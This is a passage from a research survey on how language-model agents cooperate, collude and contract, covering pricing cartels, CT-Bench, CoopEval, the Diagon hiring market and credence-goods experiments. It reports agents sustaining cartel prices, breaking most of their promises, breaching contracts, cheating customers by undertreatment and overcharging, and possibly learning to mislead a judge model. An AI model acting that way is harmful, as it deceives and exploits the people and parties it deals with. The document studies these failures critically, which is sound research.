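Most of these results fit the theory of repeated games, but the finding that three sellers charged more than two does not. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should consider restricting data sharing and encouraging a variety of algorithms.

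But high prices do not prove that sellers would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that punishes the cut by matching it will charge 1.63 in the next period, while one that doesn't punish it will stay at 1.81 or make only the smaller cut that maximises its current profit.

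Only one of nine prompted language models punished price cuts in this game. Several others appeared to follow fixed rules that had little to do with the market, since changing the unit of currency moved their prices closer to or further from the monopoly level. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. Two groups of these models earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only one group responded to price cuts by cutting its own prices, and it did so reliably in four of nine training runs.

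High prices hurt customers whatever the cause, as Keppo and colleagues argue, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding sellers' prices from one another can weaken a cartel that depends on punishment, but it would not correct a seller that misreads its market.

### Telling cooperation from a cartel

Whether an agreement is a cartel depends on how it affects people outside it. Its form is not enough to tell, because agents that share a machine and sellers that share customers may both take turns, watch for cheating and penalise it. When B gives way to A, the total reward rises by 3.2, and the only agent that loses time has accepted payment for it. When the two sellers charge 3 for a job that costs 1, they create nothing, and their gain comes from a buyer who had no say. If another buyer values the job at only 2, the high price also prevents a trade that would have created a surplus of 1.

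An agreement can harm an outsider without being a cartel. If A pays B for the machine and a third agent has to wait a little longer, that agent loses out, as a shopper does when somebody else buys the last item. The deal can still raise the total benefit to all three. It becomes more like a cartel if A and B agree to keep the third agent away from the machine so that they can charge that agent for access.

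Requiring every signatory's consent to a contract protects only the signatories. An escrow service or simulator that enforces any contract two agents accept would enforce a promise to give way, but also a price floor agreed between two sellers. To enforce the first without the second, the operator has to check at whose expense the agents gain, and refuse to enforce agreements between competing sellers on what to charge customers.

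## Contracts negotiated by language-model agents

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the contract and the agents chose little more than a number, such as the size of a fine. Language-model agents can draft the terms themselves, in ordinary sentences or in code, and they rarely fail to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts when only the buyer had private information about demand. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, excluding the cost of delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Reaching agreement is easier than writing terms that cover everything the agents need and ensuring that the agents comply.

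### A board game with three kinds of contract

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies both problems with a game called CT-Bench. Two agents, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the bottom right corner. To enter a square, an agent must use up one chip of that square's colour. The start and the goal are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue chips, and each also has two green ones. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing if it doesn't. The shortest route takes six moves, so an agent that supplies one chip for each move ends with 10 chips and 70 points. The best possible combined score is 140.

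On 20 of the 80 boards, each agent can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In one version of the game, agents swap chips on the spot. In the other, they can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. When the time comes, an agent may refuse to pay or may have run out of the right chips. In both versions, the researchers also let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move, for up to eight turns. They tested three kinds:

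- **Coded squares:** the agents agree who will pay for which squares. A judge model turns the deal into a list that software can execute, and both agents have to approve the list. The software then transfers the chips automatically. An agent that can't supply a chip it owes scores zero.
- **Natural-language squares:** the agents negotiate the same kind of deal, but nobody turns it into a list. The judge model rereads the whole conversation at each move and decides whether the deal covers it.
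- **Shared points:** each agent can promise the other up to 20 of its final points if it reaches the goal. Software makes the transfer at the end.

Each model played against a copy of itself and was instructed to care only about its own score. All six models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The table gives averages over all models and boards. Inequality runs from 0, when both agents score the same, to 0.5, when one agent gets all the points.

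| | Share of best total | Both finish | Inequality | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swaps, no contract** | 81% | 65% | 0.18 | – |
| Swaps, coded squares | 84% | 71% | 0.16 | – |
| Swaps, natural-language squares | 73% | 53% | 0.21 | – |
| Swaps, shared points | 82% | 66% | 0.17 | – |
| **Promises, no contract** | 77% | 60% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Promises, coded squares | 89% | 79% | 0.12 | 29% |
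| Promises, natural-language squares | 75% | 57% | 0.21 | 33% |
| Promises, shared points | 78% | 62% | 0.17 | 30% |

Coded contracts gave the highest total in both versions, but they helped much more when agents could otherwise only make promises than when they could swap. This fits the idea that contracts mainly solve the commitment problem, because a swap is complete as soon as it happens and leaves little to enforce.

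The contracts did not make agents much more likely to keep their promises. Agents with coded contracts still broke 29% of their promises, but they made 38% fewer promises because the contract had already secured some of the squares.

Models varied widely in how often they kept their promises. Against copies of themselves, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents broke 1% of their promises and Qwen-3-30B agents broke 94%. Wyse and colleagues also paired Qwen-3-30B with GPT-4.1 on the boards where each agent needs the other. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 and averaged 3.2. A coded contract raised the averages to 65.2 for Qwen and 48.5 for GPT-4.1. Two Haiku agents each scored the full 70 on these boards without a contract and only 65 with a coded one. Agents that already keep their promises have little to gain from a contract and may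 do worse by negotiating one.

### Boards where only one agent needs help

Agents find it hardest to reach a mutually beneficial deal on the 40 boards where only Blue needs help. Suppose Red can take the shortest route alone and score 70, while Blue lacks one red chip it needs to cross a square and would score nothing. If Red uses one of its chips for that square, the total score rises from 70 to 140, but Red's score falls to 65. A selfish Red will refuse unless it gets something in return.

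If Red and Blue each pay for one square on the other's route, both end with 70, so Blue gains 70 and Red gains nothing. Red gains only if Blue pays for at least two squares. With two, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65. To benefit from that deal, Red has to give up a route it can pay for itself and plan one across blue squares, relying on Blue to pay for them.

When agents could only make promises, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both agents better off than playing alone. The models found such deals on 20% of the boards when agents could swap chips. Swaps may be easier because each spare blue chip is worth 5 points to Red whatever route Red takes.

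Under the promise rules, coded contracts mostly helped Blue, whose average score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of cases on these boards, the contract gave both agents the same number of squares. In the example above, such a deal gives Blue the whole surplus, even though it looks fair. Red opened every negotiation, and in the formal contracting theorem the proposer takes the surplus. But Red could not make a final offer here, and the models may not have worked out what their position was worth.

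Points contracts were often lopsided the other way. On 39% of these boards, only one agent could receive points under the contract. In one negotiation, two GPT-4.1 agents agreed that Blue would pay Red 18 points for reaching the goal, although Blue needed only one red chip, which cost Red 5 points. If both took the shortest route, Red would end with 83 points and Blue with 57. Red bargained better when it knew how much Blue needed it. GPT-4.1 agents playing Red secured a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's chips and best route, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

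A points contract gives Red a reason to help but doesn't transfer the chip. The agents still had to arrange the transfer by swap or promise, which may be why these contracts raised the total so little. The contracts did reduce one kind of cheating. On some boards where each agent needs the other, one of them has the chips for both squares next to the goal, so it can finish and then refuse to help. With a points contract, such agents broke 21% of their promises at those squares instead of 30%.

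### Natural language and code

Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract. On boards where each agent needed two chips and promises were the only other way to trade, both agents finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

Natural-language and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per agent, so most agents still had to arrange further help. Agents accepted 0.7 extra promises per game under a natural-language contract, compared with 1.4 under a coded one. When they explained why they had declined a trade, they cited the contract in 94% of cases under a natural-language contract and 74% under a coded one.

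Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language contract. The models may have done so because they were not required to check it. Before a coded contract takes effect, both agents have to approve a list of squares, so a missing square is easy to spot. Two agents that agree in natural language to cover each other's "critical" squares may each believe they are safe until one reaches a square the other never meant to include.

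In one published negotiation, two GPT-4.1 agents made several mistakes before agreeing on a workable contract. Red first offered a red chip for a blue square. Both agents then treated the green goal square as red and overlooked a red square on Blue's route. Blue eventually noticed, and they agreed that Blue would supply chips for three blue squares and Red would supply chips for two red squares and the goal. Blue also insisted several times that it could finish alone, which was impossible on that board.

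The judge model seems to have caused few of the failures. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, it approved only three by mistake, each time because it confused one square with another nearby. However, checking only approved moves would miss any that the judge wrongly refused. An agent might also learn to phrase its messages in ways that mislead a judge, which would be harder with a list that both sides have approved.

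### How mediators differ from contracts

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares contracts with three other ways of sustaining cooperation: repetition, reputation and mediators. It uses four dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma.
- A three-player public goods game, in which each unit an agent contributes returns only half a unit to that agent.
- A trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides whether to share the proceeds.
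- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.

The agents choose a contract the same way they choose a mediator. Each agent proposes a design and votes for every design it approves of, and the design with the most votes wins. A contract specifies how much an agent pays or receives for each action, and it takes effect only if every agent signs.

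A contract changes what each action earns, which requires rewards that agents can transfer, but each agent still chooses its own action. A mediator chooses the action for any agent that delegates to it, without changing the payoffs, so it must have the power to act for that agent.

A mediator cannot compensate an agent for taking a worse role, because it does not transfer rewards between agents. The mediators in CoopEval also play the same action for everyone who delegates, so they could not have one agent clean a river while another eats apples. In all four games, a contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the others do, but no mediator can make delegating the better choice in that sense in the trust game or the traveller's dilemma.

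### The size of each effect

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models, all at least about a year old, were told to maximise their own points. They played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

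| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners, recent record visible** | 0.32 | – |
| **Changing partners, longer chain of records visible** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. As a result, it had the lowest score, and selection eliminated it.

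Contracts did better than mediators in the equal mix largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. The difference disappeared once selection made these two models less common. The near-perfect scores after selection therefore mainly reflect the models that handled each mechanism best.

Since the group uses only one proposal, a single good one can be enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two agents have different roles, only 50 to 67% of most models' proposals did this.

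Contracts also led some models to earn more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually went away as defectors became even rarer.

### Why cooperation weakens when partners change

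An agent that defects against a fixed partner can expect that partner to retaliate. When partners change every round, strangers have to punish the agent instead, and they first have to interpret its record. Suppose B defected against A because A had cheated someone else. A new partner who sees only B's own games would think B was a cheat. The partner also needs A's earlier history to see that B was punishing A.

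A longer chain of records lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23 in the tests, although in theory it should have helped. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter and that the agents had no shared norm for interpreting it. Under these rules, 58% of the agents' explanations for their decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

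The models also defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Under these conditions, a few defectors can spoil cooperation for everyone, because each defection leads to more defections against other partners.

This is a problem for short-lived contracts, where agents may never meet again. A reputation system can substitute for repeated dealings, but those tested in CoopEval recovered less than a third of the possible gain. Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism, so a simpler reputation score or an agreed norm might do better.

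### A marketplace with cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tests similar ideas in a longer and more complicated setting. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods. They lose 1 for each unit they make and gain 3 for each unit they consume of the other two goods. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods gains 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that receives an offer can also take the goods and deliver nothing.

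The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. After every 50 rounds, the researchers added programs that always cheated, and by the end there were 16 of them. The table shows the average total gain of an honest agent.

| Rules | Total gain | Compared with talk only |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator** | 1,556 | +29% |
| **Agents can drop and choose trading partners** | 1,352 | +12% |
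| **Regulator that fines and suspends agents** | 1,288 | +7% |
| **Talk only** | 1,209 | – |
| **Contracts with a penalty for breach** | 1,130 | −7% |
| **Public reputation scores** | 1,105 | −9% |
| **Paid complaints to an adjudicator** | 852 | −30% |
| **Agents can pay to punish others** | 685 | −43% |

The mediator was already ahead in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, and honest agents' gains rose further as more cheats joined. Agents delegated 57.8% of trades and none of the rest ended in cheating, so the mediator's advantage cannot come only from the cheating it directly prevented. The researchers suggest the option to delegate also deterred agents from cheating in direct trades. They then replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs running on the same language model. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market kept working.

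The study's results match CoopEval's on mediators but not on contracts. In CoopEval, the group votes for one contract and signs it once before a single choice. In the marketplace, each contract covered one delivery and needed its own proposal, review and signature. Of 4,817 contracts, 30% were rejected or expired unanswered. Another 3,330 came due, and agents breached 21% of those despite a penalty of 6, twice the value of a traded unit. The cheating programs may account for some of these breaches.

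The two studies also start from different baselines. Almost no agents cooperate in CoopEval's one-off games without help, so a contract has a lot of room to increase cooperation. The marketplace agents dealt with the same seven to nine neighbours for 200 rounds and could see each neighbour's record. Repetition may already have kept most of them honest, in which case contracts could add little besides administrative work.

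In the marketplace, honest agents gained only 7% less under contracting than under talk alone, even though contracting produced 2,717 trades and talk alone produced 12,563. The number of trades is therefore a poor measure of what the market achieved, and the researchers overstate the case against contracts when they use it to describe contracting as a collapse. They also ran each condition only once. One version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' gains by 14%. If that increase was due to chance, the mediator's 15% lead over the next-best rules could be too.

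### What the enforcer has to see and control

All these contracts depend on enforcement from outside the agents. In CT-Bench, software moves the chips and can set an agent's score to zero. In CoopEval and the marketplace, the simulator has access to every action and adjusts the rewards. Even so, enforcement can't always deliver what the contract promised. If an agent in CT-Bench has already spent the chip it owes, the penalty sets its score to zero, but its partner still doesn't get the chip.

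Agents often break contracts that nothing enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, depending on the test. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not stop the breaches. Instructing agents not to breach, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but the agents also earned much less.

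These contracts also often had gaps. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairs of models negotiated terms that would benefit both sides. Unless prompted, agents left out clauses saying what should happen if, for example, prices jumped or a delivery was lost. If such an event occurs, an enforcer can do little, because the agents never agreed what they would owe each other.

Agents can avoid relying on a single judge or operator by putting their contract on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no one party controls. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work of this kind. In the interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro explains that agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a contract, write it as a program and deploy it on a blockchain, which then enforces it. Marro's team now wants to move from two agents to large groups that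 design whole protocols for working together. Marro gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how often the agents succeed.

Marro's claim that these enforcement systems "cannot be undermined" can apply only to what the ledger controls. A program can hold a deposit and release it on a given signal, but somebody still has to report truthfully whether the food arrived in good condition. The program will also carry out a mistaken term, such as the red chip that the GPT-4.1 agent offered for a blue square. A contract written both as legal prose and as code would give a court something to interpret if the code went wrong. Two companies say their agents have signed such a contract, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*.

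### When the agents can renegotiate

An enforcer may also have to stop the parties from replacing their contract with a new deal. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested this with two much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for its only possible buyer, which raises the product's value to that buyer from 10 to 22. If the buyer names the price afterwards, it can offer 1, and the seller will accept because losing 7 is better than losing 8. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the product, and the surplus of 4 is lost.

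An option contract can solve this problem. The buyer gets the right to buy at 15, and if it doesn't use that right, no sale can ever take place. The buyer will then pay 15 for an adapted product worth 22, but not for an unadapted one worth 10. The seller earns 15 − 8 = 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it will offer 1 again. The table shows how often sellers invested, alongside results from Hoppe and Schmitz's earlier experiment with people.

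| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 41.5% | 0% |
| **Option, with a new offer allowed** | 67.2% | 0% |
| **Option, with no other sale allowed** | 90.9% | 100% |

The people treated even the weaker contract as worth something, but the agents behaved as game theory predicts. The pattern barely changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. To protect the investment, the enforcer therefore has to block a later sale that both parties would accept at the time.

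A renegotiable option can even discourage investment. When the seller named the price instead, every seller adapted the product if there was no contract, and none did under the renegotiable option. With the numbers above, a seller without a contract earns 22 − 8 = 14 by adapting the product and 10 by not adapting it. Under the option, the buyer would take the adapted product for 15, leaving the seller with 15 − 8 = 7, so the seller earns more by not adapting it and charging 10.

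## Markets in which AI agents hire one another

Most agents in the previous section already had a partner to negotiate with. An agent hiring in an open market has to choose a worker from many strangers and later judge whether the work is good. Several simulated markets show how language-model agents handle both problems.

### Work that is hard to judge

Suppose good work is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a worker 6, while careless work is worth nothing and costs the worker 1. They agree on a price of 8, and the buyer can't tell which it got until after it has paid. The worker gains 2 by doing the job well and 7 by doing it badly. This is moral hazard, in which one side can take a hidden action after the deal to benefit itself at the other's expense. Kraus's contracts solve the problem by tying payment to results, which requires a result the buyer can observe.

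Adverse selection arises when workers differ before the deal in ways the buyer can't see, as the cars in Akerlof's market differ in quality. Suppose half of the workers can do only careless work. A job done by a random worker is then worth 5 on average, so the buyer offers at most 5, and the good workers, whose costs are 6, refuse.

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, trace both problems to incomplete information and expect them to persist when AI agents enter labour markets. Reputation is a common remedy. A record of past jobs helps buyers recognise good workers and gives workers a reason to do each job properly. But reputation works only if the record is accurate and the worker expects to need it again.

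### One job in Diagon

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built Diagon, a simulated market in which 25 agents hire one another. The agents run on inexpensive models from five families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and GPT). Each starts with $1 and has one of five specialities, such as data science or web and media work. Every agent is both a poster, which offers jobs, and a contractor, which bids for other agents' jobs. A job goes through seven steps:

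1. **Posting.** Each agent receives two tasks per round and has to put both on the market.
2. **Bidding.** Other agents see the task, its reward and how well the poster has paid in the past. They submit sealed bids, each with a price and a proposed approach.
3. **Selection.** The poster compares the prices, proposals and bidders' records, then picks a winner or rejects them all. A job that finds no contractor returns with a reward 15% higher.
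4. **Execution.** The contractor chooses a Claude model to do the work and decides how much reasoning to pay for. If the job matches its speciality, it can also supply instructions and helper scripts.
5. **Inspection.** The poster examines the output and the contractor's record.
6. **Payment.** The poster pays between 50% and 100% of the bid, at its own discretion.
7. **Recording.** The system adds the percentage paid to both agents' public histories.

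Suppose the task earns the poster $8, the winning bid is $4 and the work costs the contractor $1. If we ignore the small cost of making decisions, full payment leaves the poster with $4 and the contractor with $3. If the poster pays only half the price, it leaves itself with $6 and the contractor with $1. Both sides face moral hazard, because the contractor has not guaranteed any level of quality and the poster has not guaranteed more than half the price.

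The poster also collects its full $8 even if the work is useless, so a self-interested poster has no direct reason to want good work. This makes Diagon an odd model of hiring, because a real buyer loses something when a job fails. The poster does best by accepting a low bid and paying half of it, unless a poor payment record would deter future contractors.

The main experiment consisted of three runs of 24 rounds, with 1,957 transactions in total. Every six rounds, the poorest agent left the market and the richest produced a successor with the same model and speciality. The successor took over the departed agent's remaining money but had to build its own reputation.

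### Whether hiring made the agents richer

Agents in the market ended with an average of $166.0, compared with $50.5 for agents that did all their own tasks. Liu and colleagues describe this as 3.2 times the wealth. Wealth was also more equal in the market, although a few agents won a disproportionate share of the contracts.

Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring rules. An agent working alone had its reward multiplied by its score, so a half-correct answer earned half the reward. In the market, the poster received the full reward whatever the score. The solitary agents scored 0.459 on average, so they would have collected about 46% of the available rewards if scores were unrelated to reward size. Paying them in full for the same work would then have more than doubled their income.

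Liu and colleagues also report profits of $2.62 per task in the market and $1.66 outside it, and say the scoring rule does not affect this measure. The best evidence that hiring helped is the quality of the work, because both groups were graded on the same tests. Work done in the market scored 0.545 on average, compared with 0.459 for agents working alone. This fits the idea that agents gain by specialising. A data specialist can bid for data jobs in the market, while a solitary agent must either do the tasks it receives or turn them down.

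Diagon does not test whether agents would choose to hire one another. Contractors were free not to bid, and a poster could reject every bid, but it could not do its own task or decline to post it. If a task would cost an agent $1 to do and the cheapest bid was $3, a self-interested agent would normally do the work itself, but in Diagon it had to pay or wait for new bids. A test of voluntary hiring would let each agent choose between doing a task, hiring someone and dropping it, with the same payment rule for all three.

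### What the disputes were about

In about 42% of transactions, the poster paid less than 95% of the bid, which is all Liu and colleagues mean by a "dispute". No one could appeal, and no third party examined the work. The table shows how payment varied with the work's score on the researchers' tests.

| Score of the work | Transactions | Average share of bid paid |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 718 | 59% |
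| **1–49%** | 78 | 67% |
| **50–99%** | 358 | 87% |
| **100%** | 803 | 98% |

Posters could clearly tell perfect work from complete failures, but on a $4 bid, a perfect job earned the contractor only about $1.55 more than a worthless one. If doing the job properly costs more than that, a contractor that cares only about the current payment does better by failing.

Most disputes were about bad work. Posters underpaid for about 160 (14%) of the 1,161 jobs that scored at least 50%. Since 42% of all transactions were disputed, this implies that roughly four-fifths of disputes involved work that scored below 50%, and that posters paid in full, or nearly so, for about one in six jobs with such scores. A market with fewer disputes could therefore be worse, if posters paid for more bad work.

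Liu and colleagues call Diagon a partial lemons market, after Akerlof's term for bad used cars, because posters struggled to judge work of middling quality. As evidence, they cite a correlation of only 0.16 between score and payment across the 796 jobs that scored below 50%. But 718 of those jobs scored exactly zero, so their scores could explain little of the variation in payment. The dispute rate of 41 to 65% for work that scored between 30 and 70% is better evidence that posters struggled to judge such work.

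The reputation system may have made this harder. When a poster pays half price, both agents' records show only a payment of 50%, so other agents can't use them to tell a poster that cheats from one that received useless work, or a cheated contractor from an incompetent one. CoopEval's agents had similar difficulty telling a cheat from an agent that had punished one. Separate marks for quality and payment would help, although somebody would still have to assign them honestly.

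Agents with better records tended to become richer in Diagon, with a correlation of 0.44 to 0.50. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that receives a larger share of each bid has both a better record and more money.

### Revealing identities and changing instructions

Liu and colleagues also changed one feature of the market at a time. The largest effect came from showing agents which model family they were dealing with, which reduced the share of trades between different families from 86% to 67%. They call this self-segregation. With five agents per family, 20 of an agent's 24 possible partners belong to another family, so random matching would produce about 83%. The agents therefore favoured their own family once they could recognise it, although most of their trades were still with other families.

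Liu and colleagues' argument that this preference removed the gains from specialisation is less certain. An agent's speciality was separate from its model family, and all contractors could use the same Claude models to do the work. Model family mainly affected decisions such as how much to bid and which Claude model to use.

Instructions about character had mixed effects:

- **Honest** agents had more disputes, and contractors received less. Liu and colleagues explain that an honest assessment of poor work leads to conflict. It may also have led to more accurate payments.
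- **Adversarial** agents traded less with other families. This effect was larger than the increase in disputes.
- **Collaborative** agents produced work of lower quality.

Stronger competition did more harm. All measured outcomes were worse when three agents left the market every three rounds than when one left every six.

Liu and colleagues conclude that neutral instructions work best and that remedies from human markets can backfire. The evidence is weak because they ran each variation only once. Their statistical tests use individual transactions as data points, but transactions in the same run affect one another through prices and reputations. A second run could have produced different results, especially where the effects were small.

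### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

A poster in Diagon knows which task it wants done, but an agent that hires another to repair a failing program may not know whether the program needs a small patch or a complete rewrite. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to rely on the seller to say what is necessary.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, but only the seller can tell which. The seller can provide a cheap treatment, which costs it 2 and solves only small problems, or a thorough one, which costs it 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stays out of the market gets 1.6.

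Each seller announces a price for each treatment, and buyers then choose a seller or stay out. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the thorough one for a small problem (overtreatment), or charging for the thorough treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules:

- In a **free market**, sellers can cheat in all three ways.
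- Under **verifiability**, buyers can see which treatment they received, so sellers cannot overcharge.
- Under **liability**, sellers have to solve the problem, so they cannot undertreat.

The table shows the proportion of buyers that entered the market when they could trade only once. Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' instructions.

| Sellers' instructions | Free market | Verifiability | Liability |
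|---|---|---|---|
| **No stated goal** | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Maximise own payoff** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Care only about fairness** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Maximise joint payoff** | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

Buyers had good reason to avoid the free market. Sellers with no stated goal charged about 8 for the thorough treatment but planned to always give the cheap one instead. The cheap treatment works half the time, so a buyer could expect to lose 3 on average.

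Verifiability should work if the seller earns the same from either treatment. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 each way, so it has no reason to cheat, and the buyer expects to gain 5. But sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 and 7, earning 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the thorough one. They usually sold the cheap treatment to buyers who needed the thorough one. A buyer could then expect to gain only 1, less than by staying out, yet every buyer entered. Verifiability restored trade in this case because the buyers misread the sellers' incentives.

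Liability restored trade no matter what instructions the sellers had. Sellers with selfish goals or no stated goals charged 8 for every problem, which still left the buyer with 2. Overcharging under liability moves money from the buyer to the seller without wasting any. Erlei had found the same pattern in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), where all buyers entered the market under liability and only sellers instructed to care about fairness charged honestly.

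However, liability assumes that somebody can force the seller to solve the problem. Erlei and Meub point out that fraud and negligence are often impossible to prove. Liability is more practical for a program that has to pass agreed tests than for legal advice whose value may not become clear for years.

### Why cheating survived repeated dealings

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. Sellers lowered their prices over the first few rounds, and most buyers started entering the market, but selfish sellers and those with no stated goal kept cheating.

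Under verifiability, buyers looking for low prices made honest treatment unprofitable by pushing the price of the thorough treatment below the seller's cost of 6. A seller that charges 5 and treats a big problem properly loses 1, while one that gives the cheap treatment for 3 gains 1. A buyer that always gets the cheap treatment for 3 can expect a payoff of 2. It could expect 5 from a seller with no reason to cheat, paying 3 for the cheap treatment or 7 for the thorough one.

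In half of the markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, but each buyer knew only its own experience. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved could work out that the seller had undertreated it and switch to another seller, but buyers seldom did this effectively. In the free market, sellers with no stated goal undertreated 87% of big problems when buyers could recognise sellers, and almost all when they could not. Selfish sellers undertreated nearly every time in both cases. All agents knew which round was last, so in theory a purely selfish seller had no reason to protect its reputation.

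Reputation's effect on income is harder to interpret. In the free market, it appeared to raise the group's total income from 234 to 322 when sellers had no stated goal, and to lower it from about 244 to 156 when they were selfish. The apparent drop may be due to chance. The published averages imply that selfish sellers solved 69% of their buyers' problems without reputation and 48% with it. These sellers gave the cheap treatment nearly every time, so the gap probably comes from how many buyers happened to have small problems.

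Human sellers in an earlier experiment with the same set-up cheated less consistently than the selfish AI sellers. They undertreated 73% of big problems in the free market without reputation, and 36% when buyers could both see the treatment and recognise sellers. Those two protections together did little to make selfish AI sellers more honest.

Telling sellers to care about fairness or joint payoffs nearly eliminated undertreatment. But in the free market, sellers that maximised joint payoffs set prices so low that together they lost about 60 over 16 rounds. An owner may not want to pay for an agent that treats other people's gains as its own, and the same concern applies to the prosocial agents that Huang and colleagues studied.

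### Public bids and pay for quality

Buyers can also encourage good work through what they pay for and which prices they reveal. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) tests both in AI-Work, a simulated job platform. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train a skill. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and the maximum of 1, so a skill of 0.5 rises to 0.55.

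The clients in AI-Work are not agents. A formula ranks bids by

q^0.6 × (1/x)^0.4,

where q is the worker's reputation for that type of job, from 0 to 1, and x is its bid as a fraction of the client's budget. If a worker with a reputation of 0.8 asks for the whole budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to ask for less than about 65% of it to rank higher. The platform adds some randomness to these scores before it assigns the jobs.

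Reputation is more reliable here than in Diagon because it depends on the measured quality of the work, not on what a client decides to pay. Recent jobs count for more. A newcomer starts with an estimate based on the market average, whereas Diagon shows a newcomer's average payment as zero.

In the first test, Chiu and colleagues showed agents the winning bids from the previous round. Average winning bids late in the run fell from 71% of the budget to 61%, and agents trained less because they were competing mainly on price. Visible prices made workers undercut one another in this test, although the pricing experiments described earlier showed that they can also help sellers collude. Winning bids fell under every variation of the rules the researchers tried.

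In the second test, they replaced the flat fee with a fee multiplied by the quality of the work. An agent that charges 80 and delivers work of quality 0.5 then gets 40 instead of 80. If training raises the quality to 0.55, the agent gets 44. Under a flat fee, better work improves only the agent's reputation, and so its chance of winning later jobs. Paying for quality raised the clients' average utility from 0.31 to 0.66, and the improvement also held under every variation.

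Agents trained more on average when pay depended on quality, but the size of this effect varied with how the reputation system worked. The clients' gain may therefore have come partly from better skills and partly from paying less for bad work. Paying for quality suits short-lived contracts because it rewards good work even if the worker never returns to the market. But it requires accurate measurement of quality, which Diagon's posters lacked.

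### Why a few agents can win most of the work

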